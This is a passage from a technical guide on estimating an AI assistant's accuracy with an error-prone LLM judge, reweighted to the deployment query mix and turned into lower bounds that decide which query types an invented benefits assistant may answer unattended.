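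The proof assumes that the evaluator knows the density ratio exactly and that the ratio never exceeds a fixed limit. In practice, she estimates it from a few hundred logged queries. The paper's experiments on eight benchmarks estimate how accuracy varies with features such as difficulty or question length, but don't test the deployment-weighted score. Like PPI++, the estimator needs human marks on a random sample, so the benefits calibration set is unsuitable.

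### Tests against known accuracy

Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues tested importance weighting on 1,620 ten-second recordings from 15 kinds of place, using a classifier that guesses the place from the sound. All the recordings were labelled, so they could calculate the classifier's actual accuracy on the full set. They then pretended that only some of the labels existed, chose the labelled recordings in one of five ways, and tried to estimate that accuracy. They repeated each experiment 500 times.

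When the recordings were chosen to be as different from one another as possible, the raw accuracy was too low, and weights from logistic regression brought it close to the true value with 300 labels or fewer. When one typical recording was chosen from each of many clusters, logistic regression gave an estimate that was far too high, while the other two weighting methods came close. An evaluator who doesn't already know the true accuracy would have little basis for choosing a method. A random sample needs no weights, and two of the methods made its estimate slightly too high when labels were few.

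None of the methods helped when the labelled recordings were those the classifier was least sure about. A test of questions that earlier releases got wrong would probably be just as hard to correct. Reweighting can compensate for too many long questions or too many about pensions, but not for selecting the harder questions from among those that otherwise look alike.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on one set of programming problems from scores on another. The paper tested four CodeLlama models on 2,132 problems and used a neural network to estimate the density ratio from embeddings. The average error was 1.1 points on a 100-point scale for CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution. For the share of problems solved at the first attempt, which is closer to accuracy, the paper tested only the smallest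 model, and the errors were 2.2 and 2.1 points.

For an evaluator, the more useful finding may be that the error depends heavily on how the ratio is estimated. When Shi and colleagues replaced their network with a mixture of 80 bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the average CodeBLEU error rose from 1.1 to 29 points. A plain linear regression that predicted each problem's score from its embedding, with no weights, was off by only 1.7 points. With a few hundred logged queries, weighting by a handful of well-chosen query types looks safer than fitting a complex density model.

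### How much weights can change a score

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested how sensitive benchmark scores are to the weight given to each prompt. They used four benchmarks, with between 8 and 14 models for each, most of them from 2023 or earlier. For each benchmark, they drew 100,000 sets of random prompt weights and recalculated the scores. On three benchmarks, a model's accuracy could change by up to 10%. On the fourth, a summarisation task, scores changed by up to 3%. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models changed places in about half of the draws.

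The 10% comes from the extremes of 100,000 draws. Weights drawn this way have no connection with topic or difficulty, so they act much like drawing a new sample of prompts. For a model that is right on 80% of 1,200 prompts, a typical draw would move the score by only about 1.2 points. The swaps on ANLI mean that the top two models were practically tied. Real deployment mixes differ from a test more systematically, because a whole type of query becomes more or less common at once. In the benefits example, that moves the corrected accuracy by 12 points.

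Later work tends to specify weights. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives 40% of its summary score to school mathematics problems, 30% to harder mathematics, 20% to science questions and 10% to a test of truthfulness. It also recalculates the score with equal weights and with weights that favour single tasks, and warns against treating small gaps as decisive. Both are good practices, but the study presents its weights as illustrative. They reflect priorities, whereas the benefits evaluator's weights are estimates of what employees ask.

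### When the answers change and the queries don't

Importance weighting and post-stratification both assume that only the mix of queries has changed. If the chance that a given query is answered correctly has also changed, no set of weights will correct the score.

Suppose the employer changes its pension plan in March and nobody updates the assistant's documents. Employees ask the same questions as before, so the deployment shares, the weights and the 73.3% estimate don't change. If accuracy on calculations has fallen from 74.6% to 50%, the true overall accuracy is 64.6%, but detecting the drop requires marking some new answers.

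Weighting can make a good estimate worse. Suppose a logging fault cuts off the end of each message, so that half of the exceptions look like routine look-ups. The recorded shares become 52.5%, 35% and 12.5%, and an evaluator who updates her weights to match them estimates accuracy at 80.7%. The assistant still receives the full messages, so its accuracy is still 73.3%.

The faulty database join in Leest and colleagues' music-service study distorted the weights in the same way. It made active subscribers appear inactive, so reweighting gave more weight to older records of people who really had stopped listening, and who were much more likely to cancel. The researchers also ran tests on twelve public datasets in which the population had shifted and some of the model's inputs had gone missing. Assuming nothing had changed gave an average error of 3.4 points in accuracy. Importance weighting,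 with weights capped at 5, reduced this to 2.6. Applying the same fault to the older data before weighting reduced it to 1.7, but that requires knowing the fault, which the researchers had introduced themselves in these experiments.

### Query types missing from the test

A query type that appears in the log but not in the test has no measured accuracy to weight, and computing its density ratio would mean dividing by zero. Shi and colleagues formally require that every kind of prompt in the target set can also occur in the source set. When this condition fails, the evaluator can still give limits on the overall accuracy.

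Let $u$ be the share of queries that are of an untested type, and $\theta$ the accuracy on the rest. The untested answers might all be wrong or all be right, so

$$(1-u)\,\theta \;\le\; \text{overall accuracy} \;\le\; (1-u)\,\theta + u$$

Suppose 5% of benefits queries are about share options, which the test doesn't cover, and the other three types keep their proportions among the remaining 95%. Overall accuracy is then between 0.95 × 73.3% = 69.6%, if the assistant gets every share-option query wrong, and 69.6% + 5% = 74.6%, if it gets them all right. These limits don't include sampling error, which the next section adds. The gap between them always equals the uncovered share $u$, so a type with a small share can lower the average only slightly, however badly the assistant handles it.

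Leaving out the share-option queries and rescaling the other types' proportions would give 73.3% again, which assumes that the assistant gets 73.3% of share-option queries right. The evaluator may be able to justify a narrower range. If the benefits team thinks these queries are at least as hard as exceptions, she could take 35.7% as the assistant's likely maximum accuracy on them, which lowers the upper limit to 71.4%. She should then publish that assumption with the figure.

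Marking a small number of answers narrows the range more reliably. If specialists mark the answers to 40 random share-option queries and pass 20, the 95% interval for that type is roughly 35% to 65%. But the type is only 5% of the mix, so overall accuracy would be between about 71.3% and 72.9%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other three types.

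## Combining the uncertainties into a lower bound

The corrected and reweighted accuracy of 73.3% depends on the judge's verdicts on 2,000 test answers, its error rates on 300 marked answers, and the mix of 500 logged queries. To find a lower bound, the benefits evaluator works out how much chance in each sample could have changed this figure and adds up the effects.

### The variance, term by term

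The delta method treats the correction formula as a straight line near the estimate. If the estimate moves by $c$ points for each point of error in an input, that input contributes $c^2$ times its variance. When the inputs come from independent samples, these contributions add up to the variance of the estimate.

For a single query type, the corrected accuracy is $\theta = (p + t - 1)/J$, where $p$ is the judge's acceptance rate, $t$ its specificity, $s$ its sensitivity and $J = s + t - 1$. The effects of small changes in the three inputs are

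$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial p} = \frac{1}{J}, \qquad \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial t} = \frac{1-\theta}{J}, \qquad \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial s} = -\frac{\theta}{J}$$

An error in specificity matters most when many answers are wrong, and an error in sensitivity matters most when many are right. With $n$ test answers, $m_0$ marked wrong answers and $m_1$ marked correct ones, the variance that Lee and colleagues use is

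$$\text{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Dividing by $J^2$ multiplies all three terms by 5.7 for exceptions, where $J$ is 0.42, and by 2.2 for the other types, where $J$ is 0.67.

The evaluator needs the variance of a weighted average of three such figures. The acceptance rates come from different test answers, so their errors are independent. But all three types use the same sensitivity. If 0.97 is too high, all three corrected accuracies are too low at once, and the errors can't cancel. She therefore has to add the effects of a shared error rate across the types before squaring:

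$$\begin{aligned}\text{Var}(\theta) \approx\; & \sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k J_k^2} + \left(\sum_k \frac{w_k\theta_k}{J_k}\right)^2 \frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} \\ &+ \sum_g \left(\sum_{k \in g} \frac{w_k(1-\theta_k)}{J_k}\right)^2 \frac{t_g(1-t_g)}{m_g} + \frac{\sum_k w_k\theta_k^2 - \theta^2}{N}\end{aligned}$$

Here $w_k$ is the deployment share of type $k$, and $\theta$ without a subscript is the overall accuracy. Each $g$ is a group of types that share a specificity, measured on $m_g$ wrong answers. Exceptions form one group, and look-ups and calculations form the other. The last term accounts for uncertainty in the shares, which are estimated from $N$ logged queries. J does not appear in this term, but the correction widens the differences between the types' accuracies, so errors in the shares matter more.

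For specificity on exceptions, the effect per point is 0.25 × 0.643/0.42 = 0.38 points. The standard error of that specificity is 7.9 points, so it contributes 3.0 points to the standard error of the overall estimate. The same calculation for each source gives:

| Source of error | Sample | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity on exceptions | 40 wrong answers | 3.0 points | 50% |
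| Acceptance rates | 2,000 test answers | 2.2 points | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 200 correct answers | 1.4 points | 11% |
| Deployment shares | 500 logged queries | 1.1 points | 6% |
| Specificity on other types | 60 wrong answers | 0.9 points | 5% |
| All | | **4.2 points** | 100% |

The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, or **66.3%**. The headline score's lower bound, calculated without accounting for the judge's errors, was 87.6%.

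If the evaluator had treated the three corrected accuracies as independent, she would have got a standard error of 4.1 points and a bound of 66.6%. The mistake is small here because there are only three types. If she had split look-ups and calculations into twenty types with the same error rates and still treated the accuracies as independent, the standard error would have left out most of the uncertainty about sensitivity.

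### Where the next human labels should go

Half of the variance comes from 40 answers on exceptions, so labeling more of these is the obvious way to raise the bound. If the estimates stayed the same, labeling 40 more wrong answers on exceptions would raise it to 67.2%. Labeling 40 more correct answers, or 40 more wrong answers of the other types, would leave it at 66.3% after rounding. Even an unlimited number of test answers would raise it only to 67.3%.

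To find 40 more exceptions that the system got wrong, however, the specialists would have to mark about 62 random ones, and those marks would be more useful as a direct estimate of accuracy. The corrected accuracy on exceptions has a standard error of 14 points, which is no better than averaging human marks on about 11 random exceptions. If the evaluator replaced the judge's figure for exceptions with the average of the 62 marks, and that average was again near 36%, the overall bound would rise to 68.9%. She should therefore have randomly chosen exceptions labeled next, preferably from the log, so that she can also check whether the benchmark's exceptions are as hard as the real ones.

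Sometimes she will still want to improve the error rates, for example to reuse them on several batches. The variance is then smallest when the number of labels behind each rate is proportional to

$$|\text{effect per point}| \times \sqrt{\text{rate} \times (1-\text{rate})}$$

For the benefits estimate, 300 labels would divide into about 130 correct answers, 123 wrong exceptions and 47 wrong answers of other types, compared with her current 200, 40 and 60. The lower bound would then be 67.3%.

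The simpler rule from Lee and colleagues, given earlier, uses the judge's acceptance rate and its two error rates to set the ratio of wrong to correct answers. It worked well for the benefits judge's pooled rates, but on exceptions it gives 1.8 wrong answers for each correct one, while the full variance formula gives 5.2. The two differ mainly because the rule uses the judge's acceptance rate, 70%, in place of the true accuracy, about 36%.

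The rule also depends on error rates that nobody knows before marking starts. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of, for example, 10 correct and 10 wrong answers. The evaluator adds one success and one failure to each count so that neither estimated error rate is zero, applies the rule, and collects the remaining labels in the resulting proportions. In their simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an even split. But a pilot that small gives only a rough guide. If the benefits judge had accepted all 10 correct answers and rejected 6 of the 10 wrong ones, the rule would have given 66 wrong answers out of 300, compared with 95 based on the full calibration set.

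### An adjustment for small samples

The delta method can fail badly when a count is small. Suppose the judge accepts all 20 correct answers in a calibration set. The estimated sensitivity is then 1 and its estimated variance is zero, so the formula treats sensitivity as known exactly.

Lang and Reiczigel (2014), in *Confidence limits for prevalence of disease adjusted for estimated sensitivity and specificity*, avoid this by adding imaginary observations before applying the formula. Lee and colleagues adopt their interval for judges. With $z$ as the number of standard errors (1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound), the adjusted rates are

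$$\tilde p = \frac{np + z^2/2}{n + z^2}, \qquad \tilde t = \frac{m_0 t + 1}{m_0 + 2}, \qquad \tilde s = \frac{m_1 s + 1}{m_1 + 2}$$

The 20 accepted answers out of 20 become 21 out of 22, a sensitivity of 95.5% with a standard error of 4.4 points. The evaluator puts the adjusted rates and sample sizes into the correction and the variance formula, and then shifts the centre of the interval by

$$2z^2\left(-(1-\tilde\theta)\,\frac{\tilde t(1-\tilde t)}{m_0+2} + \tilde\theta\,\frac{\tilde s(1-\tilde s)}{m_1+2}\right)$$

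These adjustments make little difference with counts this large. For the benefits test in its original mix, with pooled error rates, the lower bound is 81.8% with them and 81.5% without them.

The interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time in Lee and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Coverage stayed close to that level when they tried other combinations of sensitivity and specificity at 0.7 and 0.9, and when they used 500 calibration answers. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* also found coverage near 95% for this interval and for a Bayesian one, while several traditional intervals were much too narrow.

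Chen and colleagues found that their version of the interval tended to be too wide when the judge was weak and labels were few. On Chatbot Arena, their 90% intervals were very wide and contained the true win rate every time. They calculate the interval's limits on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between zero and 100%. For the benefits estimate, this gives a lower bound of 65.7%.

None of these simulations combined separate error rates with estimated deployment shares. An antibody survey, *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, comes closer. It weights two populations by their census shares and then applies the Lang–Reiczigel adjustment. Its preprint, *Standardization of enzyme-linked immunosorbent assays for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, reports simulations of 10,000 people in two groups, in which the intervals contained the true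 value in more than 95% of repetitions in every scenario. But the survey used one pair of error rates for both groups and could treat its census shares as exact, whereas the benefits evaluator has different error rates for each query type and only estimates of the shares. If she applies the adjustments within each query type and adds the variance of the shares, she gets about 65.9%, which is a useful check on the 66.3% but lacks the same support from simulation.

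### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat the 2,000 test answers as independent. If the evaluator had written ten questions about each clause of the benefits plan, an assistant that misread a clause would probably get several of the questions about it wrong. She would therefore learn less from those ten questions than from ten questions about different clauses.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions like these. If $y_{ic}$ is the mark for question $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar y$ the overall average, then

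$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j \neq i}(y_{ic}-\bar y)(y_{jc}-\bar y)$$

The extra sum is large when answers to questions in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. If they always were, each group would count as one question. In Miller's results for Anthropic models, accounting for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. If clustering doubled the standard error from the benefits test answers, the lower bound would fall from 66.3% to 63.8%.

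Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Miller advises averaging them first and then calculating the standard error across questions. Repetition reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the system's answers. In an example where the system's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and further repetition can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

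Since then, much of the progress has been in software. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that works from a table of evaluation items and handles cases such as repeated answers, paired comparisons and many models on many benchmarks, but it adds no new statistical method. Miller's formulas also treat each mark as correct, as Lee and colleagues note, so clustering corrects the uncertainty about the test questions but does not account for the judge's errors.

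### A bootstrap for the whole calculation

A bootstrap imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the data the evaluator already has. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but useful when the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The benefits estimate qualifies on both counts. The steps are:

1. Within each query type, draw as many groups of test questions as there were, with replacement, keeping the questions in each group together. Recalculate the acceptance rates.
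2. Draw separately, with replacement, from the marked correct answers, the marked wrong exceptions and the other marked wrong answers. Recalculate the sensitivity and both specificities.
3. Draw employees from the log with replacement, taking all of an employee's sampled queries each time. Recalculate the deployment shares.
4. Correct, reweight and record the result.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The lower bound is the 5th percentile, the value that 500 of the results fall below.

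If the calibration answers came from the test itself, steps 1 and 2 must draw the calibration and test answers together. The calibration answers should stay in the test, because they include so many wrong answers that removing them would make the test look too easy.

With ungrouped data, the bootstrap bound for the benefits assistant is about 64%, lower than the delta method's 66.3%. Raising the specificity on exceptions by ten points increases the corrected accuracy there by 12 points, but lowering it by ten reduces that accuracy by 20. The delta method uses a straight-line approximation, so it misses this asymmetry in the uncertainty. The evaluator can keep 66.3% as her bound if she chose that method in advance, but she should also report the bootstrap figure and avoid conclusions that depend on the roughly two-point difference.

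Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, applied such a bootstrap to a large study of peer review. They had 45 scientists assess individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. To estimate how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism, they also used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, giving a sensitivity of 0.871, a specificity of 0.968 and a J of 0.84.

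For each interval, the researchers drew 82 papers with replacement, keeping all of a paper's pairs together. They also drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the 70 and 94 labelled pairs, then applied the correction and set any negative results to zero. They repeated this 10,000 times.

| Reviewers compared | Pairs | Judge says they match | Corrected | 95% interval |
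|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 19,901 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 23,642 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 4,329 | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The interval for two humans is wide even though it is based on almost 20,000 pairs. Nearly all of its width comes from the specificity estimate, which depends on three mistakes in 94 pairs. With two mistakes the corrected rate would have been about 4.6%, and with four about 2.1%. Labelling more non-matching pairs would have narrowed the interval, but comparing more reviews wouldn't have.

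The first two intervals overlap heavily, and the paper treats this as a sign that AI reviewers match humans about as often as other humans do. Overlap is a poor test here, because both estimates use the same specificity and any error in it moves them together. The corrected difference is about 1.8 points and depends on the specificity only through its small effect on J. Bootstrapping the difference itself would show how certain it is. Whatever the result, the finding that AI models match each other much more often would still hold.

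In the calibration half of the bootstrap, the researchers drew the error rates as if the 164 labelled pairs were independent, but the pairs came from only 32 papers and some criticisms appeared in more than one pair. The intervals may therefore be too narrow. The first row also rests on the assumption that the judge errs at the same rates on human writing, since none of the 164 pairs compared two human criticisms. Kim and colleagues call this assumption plausible but untested.

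### Doubts that no interval contains

More data of the same kind narrows a confidence interval but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative log. The benefits bound assumes that future queries will resemble the 500 logged ones and that the judge errs on the test answers as it did on the calibration answers. It also assumes that the test is new to the assistant. Test questions are contaminated if they were in the language model's training data or if the developers used them to improve the assistant. The assistant will probably do better on contaminated questions than on new ones.

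For such doubts, the evaluator can replace an assumption with a less favourable one and recalculate. Edwards and colleagues do this across a whole grid of values. For an observed rate of 30%, they plot the corrected rate under each combination of sensitivity and specificity and leave blank the combinations that the observed rate rules out. The benefits evaluator has more than two assumptions to vary, so a table is easier to read:

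| Assumption, changed one at a time | Estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 100 of the 400 calculations were contaminated, and the judge accepted 75% of the others | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| A further 5% of queries are about share options, all answered wrongly | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| Employees' wording lowers accuracy by 5 points on every type | 68.3% | 61.3% |
| The judge's specificity on exceptions is 0.35, not 0.45 | 68.2% | 58.2% |
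| Exception queries double | 65.7% | 55.9% |

All the changed assumptions are invented, like the example itself. In the last two rows, the bound falls by more than the estimate because a lower J, or more weight on the worst-measured type, also increases the sampling error. (The last row treats the new shares as exact.)

The evaluator should publish the 66.3% with this table beside it, and say which rows she considers likely and why. Averaging the rows would produce a number with no clear meaning, because nobody has sampled the assumptions. The lowest row isn't a worst case, because two of these problems could occur together.

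She can also work backwards to find how wrong an assumption would have to be to matter. If the employer needed a bound of at least 60%, the share of exceptions could rise from 25% to about 34% before the bound fell below that. Someone on the benefits team may be able to judge whether 34% is realistic, even if they couldn't interpret a standard error.

Some uncertainties are better measured than given another row in the table. If the new human marks used to test the judge's error rates are for answers to logged queries, they would also reveal much of the contamination problem.

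### Choosing the best of several results

An ordinary 95% lower bound is above the true accuracy about 5% of the time when the evaluator chose the system without looking at its score. Suppose the supplier offers five versions of the assistant, all with a true accuracy of 73.3%. The evaluator tests each one on independent samples, with a standard error of 4.2 points, and picks the version with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about 4.9 points too high, because the winner is usually the version with the luckiest samples. The chance that the chosen version's lower bound is above its true accuracy rises from 5% to 23%.

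The problem is smaller if one version is much better than the others, since it would have won without luck. It is also smaller if all five versions share a calibration set and a log, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect which version wins.

One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error by the number of versions. With five versions, the evaluator would use a 99% bound, which is 2.33 standard errors below the estimate. If the winner's estimate were 73.3%, the bound would be 63.4%. This bound is valid however the versions' errors are related, though it can be lower than necessary when they share errors. Alternatively, she could choose the version on one set of questions and calculate an ordinary 95% bound from a fresh set. If she had estimated the judge's error rates separately for each version, she would also need fresh calibration marks, because chance errors in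 those estimates can also make a version win.

Choosing among estimators has the same effect. With pooled error rates, the benefits estimate is 75.6%, its standard error is 3.4 points and its lower bound is 70.1%. An evaluator who calculated both versions and reported the higher bound would raise the reported bound by almost four points. Even if both methods were sound, the higher of the two bounds would exceed the true accuracy more often than either one alone.

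Stopping rules can cause the same trouble. If the evaluator recalculates the bound after every batch of human marks and stops as soon as it passes the figure her employer wants, the bound has several opportunities to pass that figure by chance. She should write down the estimator, the method for calculating the bound and the number of labels before she sees any results, and report any later change together with the bound from the original plan.

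## Deciding from the lower bound what the system may do

The overall lower bound of 66.3% isn't enough for the benefits employer to decide what the assistant may do. The employer also needs to know how accurate the assistant must be for its answers to be worth giving, which depends on what wrong answers cost and what right ones save.

### The accuracy that an answer must reach

If the assistant doesn't answer a query, the benefits team will. Count that as worth zero, and let a right answer from the assistant gain $B$ and a wrong one lose $L$. If the assistant's accuracy is $a$, the expected value of letting it answer is

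$$aB - (1-a)L$$

which is positive when

$$a > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

Suppose a right answer saves the team £5 of work and a wrong one costs an average of £45 to put right (both figures are invented). The required accuracy is then 45/(45 + 5), or 90%. Only the ratio of cost to saving matters. A ratio of four to one gives 80%, and 99 to one gives 99%. Statisticians call declining to answer the reject option. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, credits Chow's 1970 work, among others, for the rule of answering only when the risk of error is low enough.

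$L$ should be an average over all wrong answers, including those that employees notice and ignore. $L$ can differ between query types. If a wrong answer about an exception cost £245, the system would need 98% accuracy on exceptions. For simplicity, the example uses 90% for every type.

### Permissions by query type

The rule is to let the assistant answer a query type unattended only if the lower bound for that type reaches the requirement. The evaluator applies the variance formula from the previous section to each type separately:

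| Query type | Corrected accuracy | Lower bound | Lower bound, allowing for three decisions | Answer unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine look-ups | 95.5% | 92.2% | 91.3% | Yes |
| Calculations | 74.6% | 68.1% | 66.2% | No |
| Exceptions | 35.7% | 12.1% | 5.2% | No |

She is making three decisions at once, so in the fourth column she divides the 5% chance of error by three, as she would when choosing among versions of the assistant. Each bound is then 2.13 standard errors below its estimate instead of 1.645, and look-ups still pass.

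A single decision for the whole assistant would be worse. The headline score of 88.8% and the overall bound of 66.3% are both below the required 90%, so using either would stop the assistant from answering anything, and the employer would forgo about £2.76 on every look-up it could have handled. If wrong answers cost £35 instead, the requirement would be 87.5%, and even the headline score's lower bound of 87.6% would meet it. The assistant would then answer everything, including exceptions, of which it gets about 36% right, and the employer would lose about £5.70 per query on average.

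Look-ups pass by a small margin, so the method of calculating the bound matters. The log-odds scale that Chen and colleagues use gives look-ups a lower bound of 90.8% for one decision and 88.7% for three. A test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) supports permitting look-ups. It starts with the rate at which the judge would reject answers if exactly 10% of them were wrong, which for look-ups is 0.03 + 0.67 × 0.10, or 9.7%. It then subtracts an allowance for sampling error in the judge's verdicts and error rates. With three decisions, look-ups pass if the judge rejects fewer than 6.6% of them, and it rejected 6.0%.

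The evaluator should follow the method she wrote down in advance and report the disagreement. She could also have specialists mark 200 random look-ups from the log. If 191 were correct, the lower bound would be about 92% without using the judge. This would also check whether employees' wording lowers accuracy, which matters more than the choice of method. If it lowers accuracy by five points, as in one row of the previous section's table, the bound for look-ups is 87.2% and they fail.

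The employer's cost estimates are rough too. A bound of 91.3% would justify letting the system answer look-ups as long as a wrong answer costs less than about ten times what a right one saves.

### Why not use the average estimate?

An employer who wants the highest expected value has a good reason to object to lower bounds. The expected value of an answer rises in a straight line with accuracy, so only the average of the plausible accuracies matters, not their spread. Suppose the system has an estimated accuracy of 91% on a fourth query type, questions about the cycle-to-work scheme, with a standard error of 3 points. The lower bound is about 86%, so the system may not answer these questions under the rule. But the expected gain from answering them is £0.50 per query, or £5,000 over 10,000 queries. An employer who often refuses permission in such cases will end up poorer than one who grants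 it.

The two approaches lead to the same decision for all three types in the benefits example, because each estimate is on the same side of 90% as its lower bound. The decisions differ only for types like the fourth, where the estimate reaches 90% but the lower bound doesn't.

The average should include doubts that the standard error leaves out. If the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-four chance that employees' wording lowers accuracy by five points, her average for the cycle scheme falls from 91% to 89.75%, which turns the expected gain into a small loss.

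The straight line also assumes that harms simply add up and that money can repair them. Suppose accuracy below 88% would lead to a £40,000 legal claim. With an estimate of 91% and a standard error of 3 points, the chance of that is about 16%, so the expected cost is about £6,300, more than the £5,000 gain. This cost comes from the uncertainty in the estimate, and an employer that included it in an expected-value calculation would also withhold permission. A wrong answer about pension transfers may be impossible to reverse, whereas the employer can easily withhold permission this month and grant it next month.

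An employer may also want to limit how often it grants permissions wrongly, especially if a supplier runs the test. When true accuracy is just below the requirement, the estimate will exceed the requirement about half the time, but a 95% lower bound will exceed it only about 5% of the time. Deciding from the estimate also gives a supplier whose system falls short a reason to run a small test. A system that is right 88% of the time has a 41% chance of scoring at least 90% on 25 answers, but only about a 3% chance on 1,000. If the lower bound must reach 90%, a test of 25 answers can never be enough, because even all 25 correct gives a bound of only 88.7%.

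This protection can often keep a good system out of use, which Feng and colleagues also count as an error. If the assistant's true accuracy on look-ups were 92%, well worth using, the benefits test would have only about one chance in four of showing that it exceeded 90%.

For the cycle scheme, the employer may do best to gather more human marks before deciding. With 10,000 queries still to come, 300 random marks would raise the expected gain from £0.50 to about £0.81 per query, because the employer could refuse permission if the accuracy turned out to be too low. That increase is worth about £3,100, and the marks would cost £1,500 at £5 each. If only 1,000 queries remained, the marks would be worth about £310, less than their cost, so an employer interested only in expected value should let the assistant answer straight away.

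The lower bound is a rough substitute for a fuller calculation that weighs the harm from errors and delay and the expense of labels. It is a reasonable default for a permission that may last for months, but the evaluator should report the estimate beside it and do the fuller calculation when the two would lead to different decisions.

### The probability that accuracy is high enough

A Bayesian evaluator would calculate the probability that accuracy exceeds the requirement. She starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior and direct marks, $S$ successes and $F$ failures give a Beta distribution:

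$$a \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+F)$$

The probability of approval is the part of this distribution above the requirement.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, apply this to software controllers trained to land a simulated aircraft-like vehicle. A landing counts as safe only if it meets all the limits on position, speed, pitch and leg contact. They require a controller to land safely 95% of the time. They approve it if the probability that it meets this requirement is at least 0.95, reject it if the probability is at most 0.05, and otherwise keep testing. They make no decision before 30 landings and stop testing at 100.

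Of the twelve controllers, one was approved, nine were rejected and two were still undecided after 100 landings. One of the undecided controllers had a success rate of 95.7%, so a simple comparison with the required 95% would have approved it, but the probability that its true rate met the requirement was only 0.57. The approved controller succeeded in 99.0% of landings, and its probability of meeting the requirement was 0.96. This probability also depends on the number of landings. Ten safe landings out of ten would give a probability of only 0.43, while 200 out of 200 would make it almost certain that the controller met the requirement.

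For direct marks and a uniform prior, this rule is close to a 95% lower bound. A controller with no failures needs 58 landings for approval under the Bayesian rule and 59 under the exact lower bound. The probability that the benefits assistant's look-ups exceed 90% accuracy would be more than 0.99. The Bayesian figure is easier to explain to a manager, but it depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives 10% accuracy the same weight as 90%, which matters little with 1,000 marks but can matter a lot with 20.

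Checking the probability after every landing also gives a weak controller several chances to pass. Under these settings, a controller just short of 95% would pass about 8% of the time. Jiang and Yang leave the frequency of false approvals and the cost of rejecting good controllers for later work. They focus on false approval because its consequences may be more severe.

The three-way rule is also useful for the benefits assistant. The upper bounds, 1.645 standard errors above the estimates, are about 81% for calculations and 59% for exceptions. Both are well below 90%, so the employer can reject unattended answering for both in this release instead of paying for more labels.

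### Answering only when the system is confident

Refusing a whole query type also loses the good answers the assistant would have given. If the assistant gives a confidence score with each answer, the employer could let it answer only the calculations for which that score is above some threshold.

Kotte shows how many queries the assistant must decline at the very least. If a share $\mu$ of its answers would be wrong and the employer tolerates a share $\alpha$ among the answers it gives, the minimum share to decline is

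$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For calculations, $\mu$ is 25.4% and $\alpha$ is 10%, so the assistant must decline at least 17% of them. For exceptions the minimum is 60%. The assistant could reach these minimums only with a perfect score, meaning that it declined only wrong answers.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for choosing the threshold. For each candidate, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that the error rate among the answers given is above $\alpha$. She keeps the thresholds for which she can reject that hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold she keeps has an error rate of at most $\alpha$.

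Suppose specialists had marked a random 300 calculations (the benefits evaluator has no such sample):

| Answer if confidence is at least | Answers given | Wrong | Share wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 0.011 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 0.016 |
| 0.80 | 170 | 15 | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 210 | 28 | 13.3% | 0.95 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing this few wrong answers or fewer if the true error rate were 10%. Dividing the 5% level among four tests requires a p-value of at most 0.0125, which only the 0.95 threshold meets. In fixed-sequence testing, the evaluator instead tests the thresholds in an order she chose before seeing the data, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Starting with the strictest, she can go down to 0.90, which lets the assistant answer 40% of calculations. At 0.80 the observed error rate is below 10%, but the evidence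 is too weak to show that the true rate is.

The same procedure works for query types. If she had planned to test look-ups first, then calculations, then exceptions, look-ups would have kept their full bound of 92.2%, and the sequence would have ended when calculations failed.

*Conformal risk control* offers a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting for which

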